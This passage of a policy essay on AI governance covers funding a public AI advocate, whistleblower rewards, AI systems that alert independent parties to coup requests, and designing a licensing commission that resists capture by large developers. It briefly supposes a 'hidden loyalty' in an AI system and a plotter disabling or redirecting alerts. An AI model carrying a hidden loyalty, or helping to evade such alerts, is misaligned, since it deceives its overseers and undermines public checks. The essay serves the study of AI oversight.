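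An AI advocate would therefore need a guaranteed budget and a duty to represent people who are poorly organised. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that the public can challenge decisions about AI only if people can organise, power is divided and independent information is available. The advocate would have to see confidential test results, which would give thieves another place to steal them from. It would also need a way to bring cases to court. In US federal courts, people who sue usually have to show that a decision harmed them personally, so the advocate might have to represent a particular customer or a small developer that had lost business.

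Whistleblowers can provide information that an advocate would never find. Under the False Claims Act, people who know of fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Congress weakened the law in 1943, and few people used it until Congress strengthened it in 1986. The government has since recovered more than $75 billion, much of it in cases that whistleblowers started. The reward matters because someone who reports an employer may never work in the industry again. But a hidden loyalty in an AI system might not involve fraud against the government, so employees of AI companies would need a broader law.

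As companies replace employees with AI, fewer people will be left to report wrongdoing. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. A false alarm could expose an innocent user's private work. A plotter would also try to switch the alerts off or have them sent to an ally, which would be harder if each alert went to two organisations with different leaders.

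### A licensing body, designed twice

Drug approval shows how difficult it is to fund a regulator. Until 1992, American taxpayers paid for the FDA's reviews of new drugs, and the reviews were slow. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. Reviews became much faster, and fees now pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. But the arrangement expires every five years, and the agency negotiates the next one with the industry. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, though FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the analysis was right, the deadlines may have done more harm than the industry funding.

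Suppose that Congress creates a similar body for AI. Developers need a licence to train a model above a certain size, and another to use it, even inside the company. The president appoints five commissioners. A staff of 200 examiners has 90 days to test each model, and fees from developers pay for everything. The largest developers could take over this body in at least three ways:

1. **They shape the entry requirements.** They offer their own safety records as a template, and the commission begins to ask every applicant for two years of data from a million users. A newcomer cannot get users without a licence. The requirement sounds prudent, but after several years no new company has received a licence.
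2. **They make the commission depend on them.** It has no data centre, so it tests models on the developers' computers with their engineers' help. Fremeth and Holburn, in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*, argue that regulators who know less than companies find it more expensive to justify new policies. The examiners therefore find it easier to approve a model than to refuse it, and many later take jobs with the developers.
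3. **They influence appointments and exemptions.** The president gives two vacancies to industry lawyers and leaves a third seat empty. The commission then grants secret exemptions on grounds of national security. The president may also benefit, because a company that has refused a surveillance contract can find itself waiting for a licence while its rival gets an exemption.

To keep the market open, Congress could create a fast lane for models no more capable than one already on the market. These models would get a licence after 30 days unless the commission gave written reasons for refusing. The commission could ask newcomers only for evidence they could produce before they had customers. This would reduce safety somewhat, because two models with similar scores can have different flaws. If the fast lane handled 30 models a year and 1% had a serious flaw that a full review would have caught,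 the commission would miss about one every three years. It would also have to exclude the most dangerous open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Excluding them would reduce misuse but weaken an important source of competition.

To make the commission less dependent, Congress could buy it a data centre, funded by a fixed tax on developers, with no negotiation over the commission's terms. Congress could also bar examiners from working for a developer for two years after they leave. Some experts would then refuse to join. If that left the commission with 120 examiners instead of 200, and each full review occupied 20 of them for three months, it could complete 24 reviews a year instead of 40.

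To protect appointments from capture, seven commissioners could serve 14-year terms, with one term ending every two years, as at the Federal Reserve. A president would normally choose only two commissioners in four years. This protection would fail if presidents could dismiss commissioners at will. The commission would have to publish every exemption within 30 days, and exemptions would expire after 90. A funded advocate could appeal against licences, refusals and exemptions. If an appeal took 45 days, a new frontier model could wait 135 days in total. The best open-weight models trail the leaders by less than that, about three or four months. Hospitals and software defenders would wait too, unless the commission gave them early access.

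Congress could start smaller, with a commission that licenses only government AI. O'Keefe and colleagues are most enthusiastic about testing AI agents before governments use them in sensitive jobs. They are unsure how much approval private developers should need, and suggest considering lighter duties for them, such as disclosing which laws their agents follow and how reliably. The smaller commission would cost start-ups little and give the largest developers less to gain from capturing it. But it would do little to stop a plot by a company's leader, because it would not examine the models that a developer uses for its own research.
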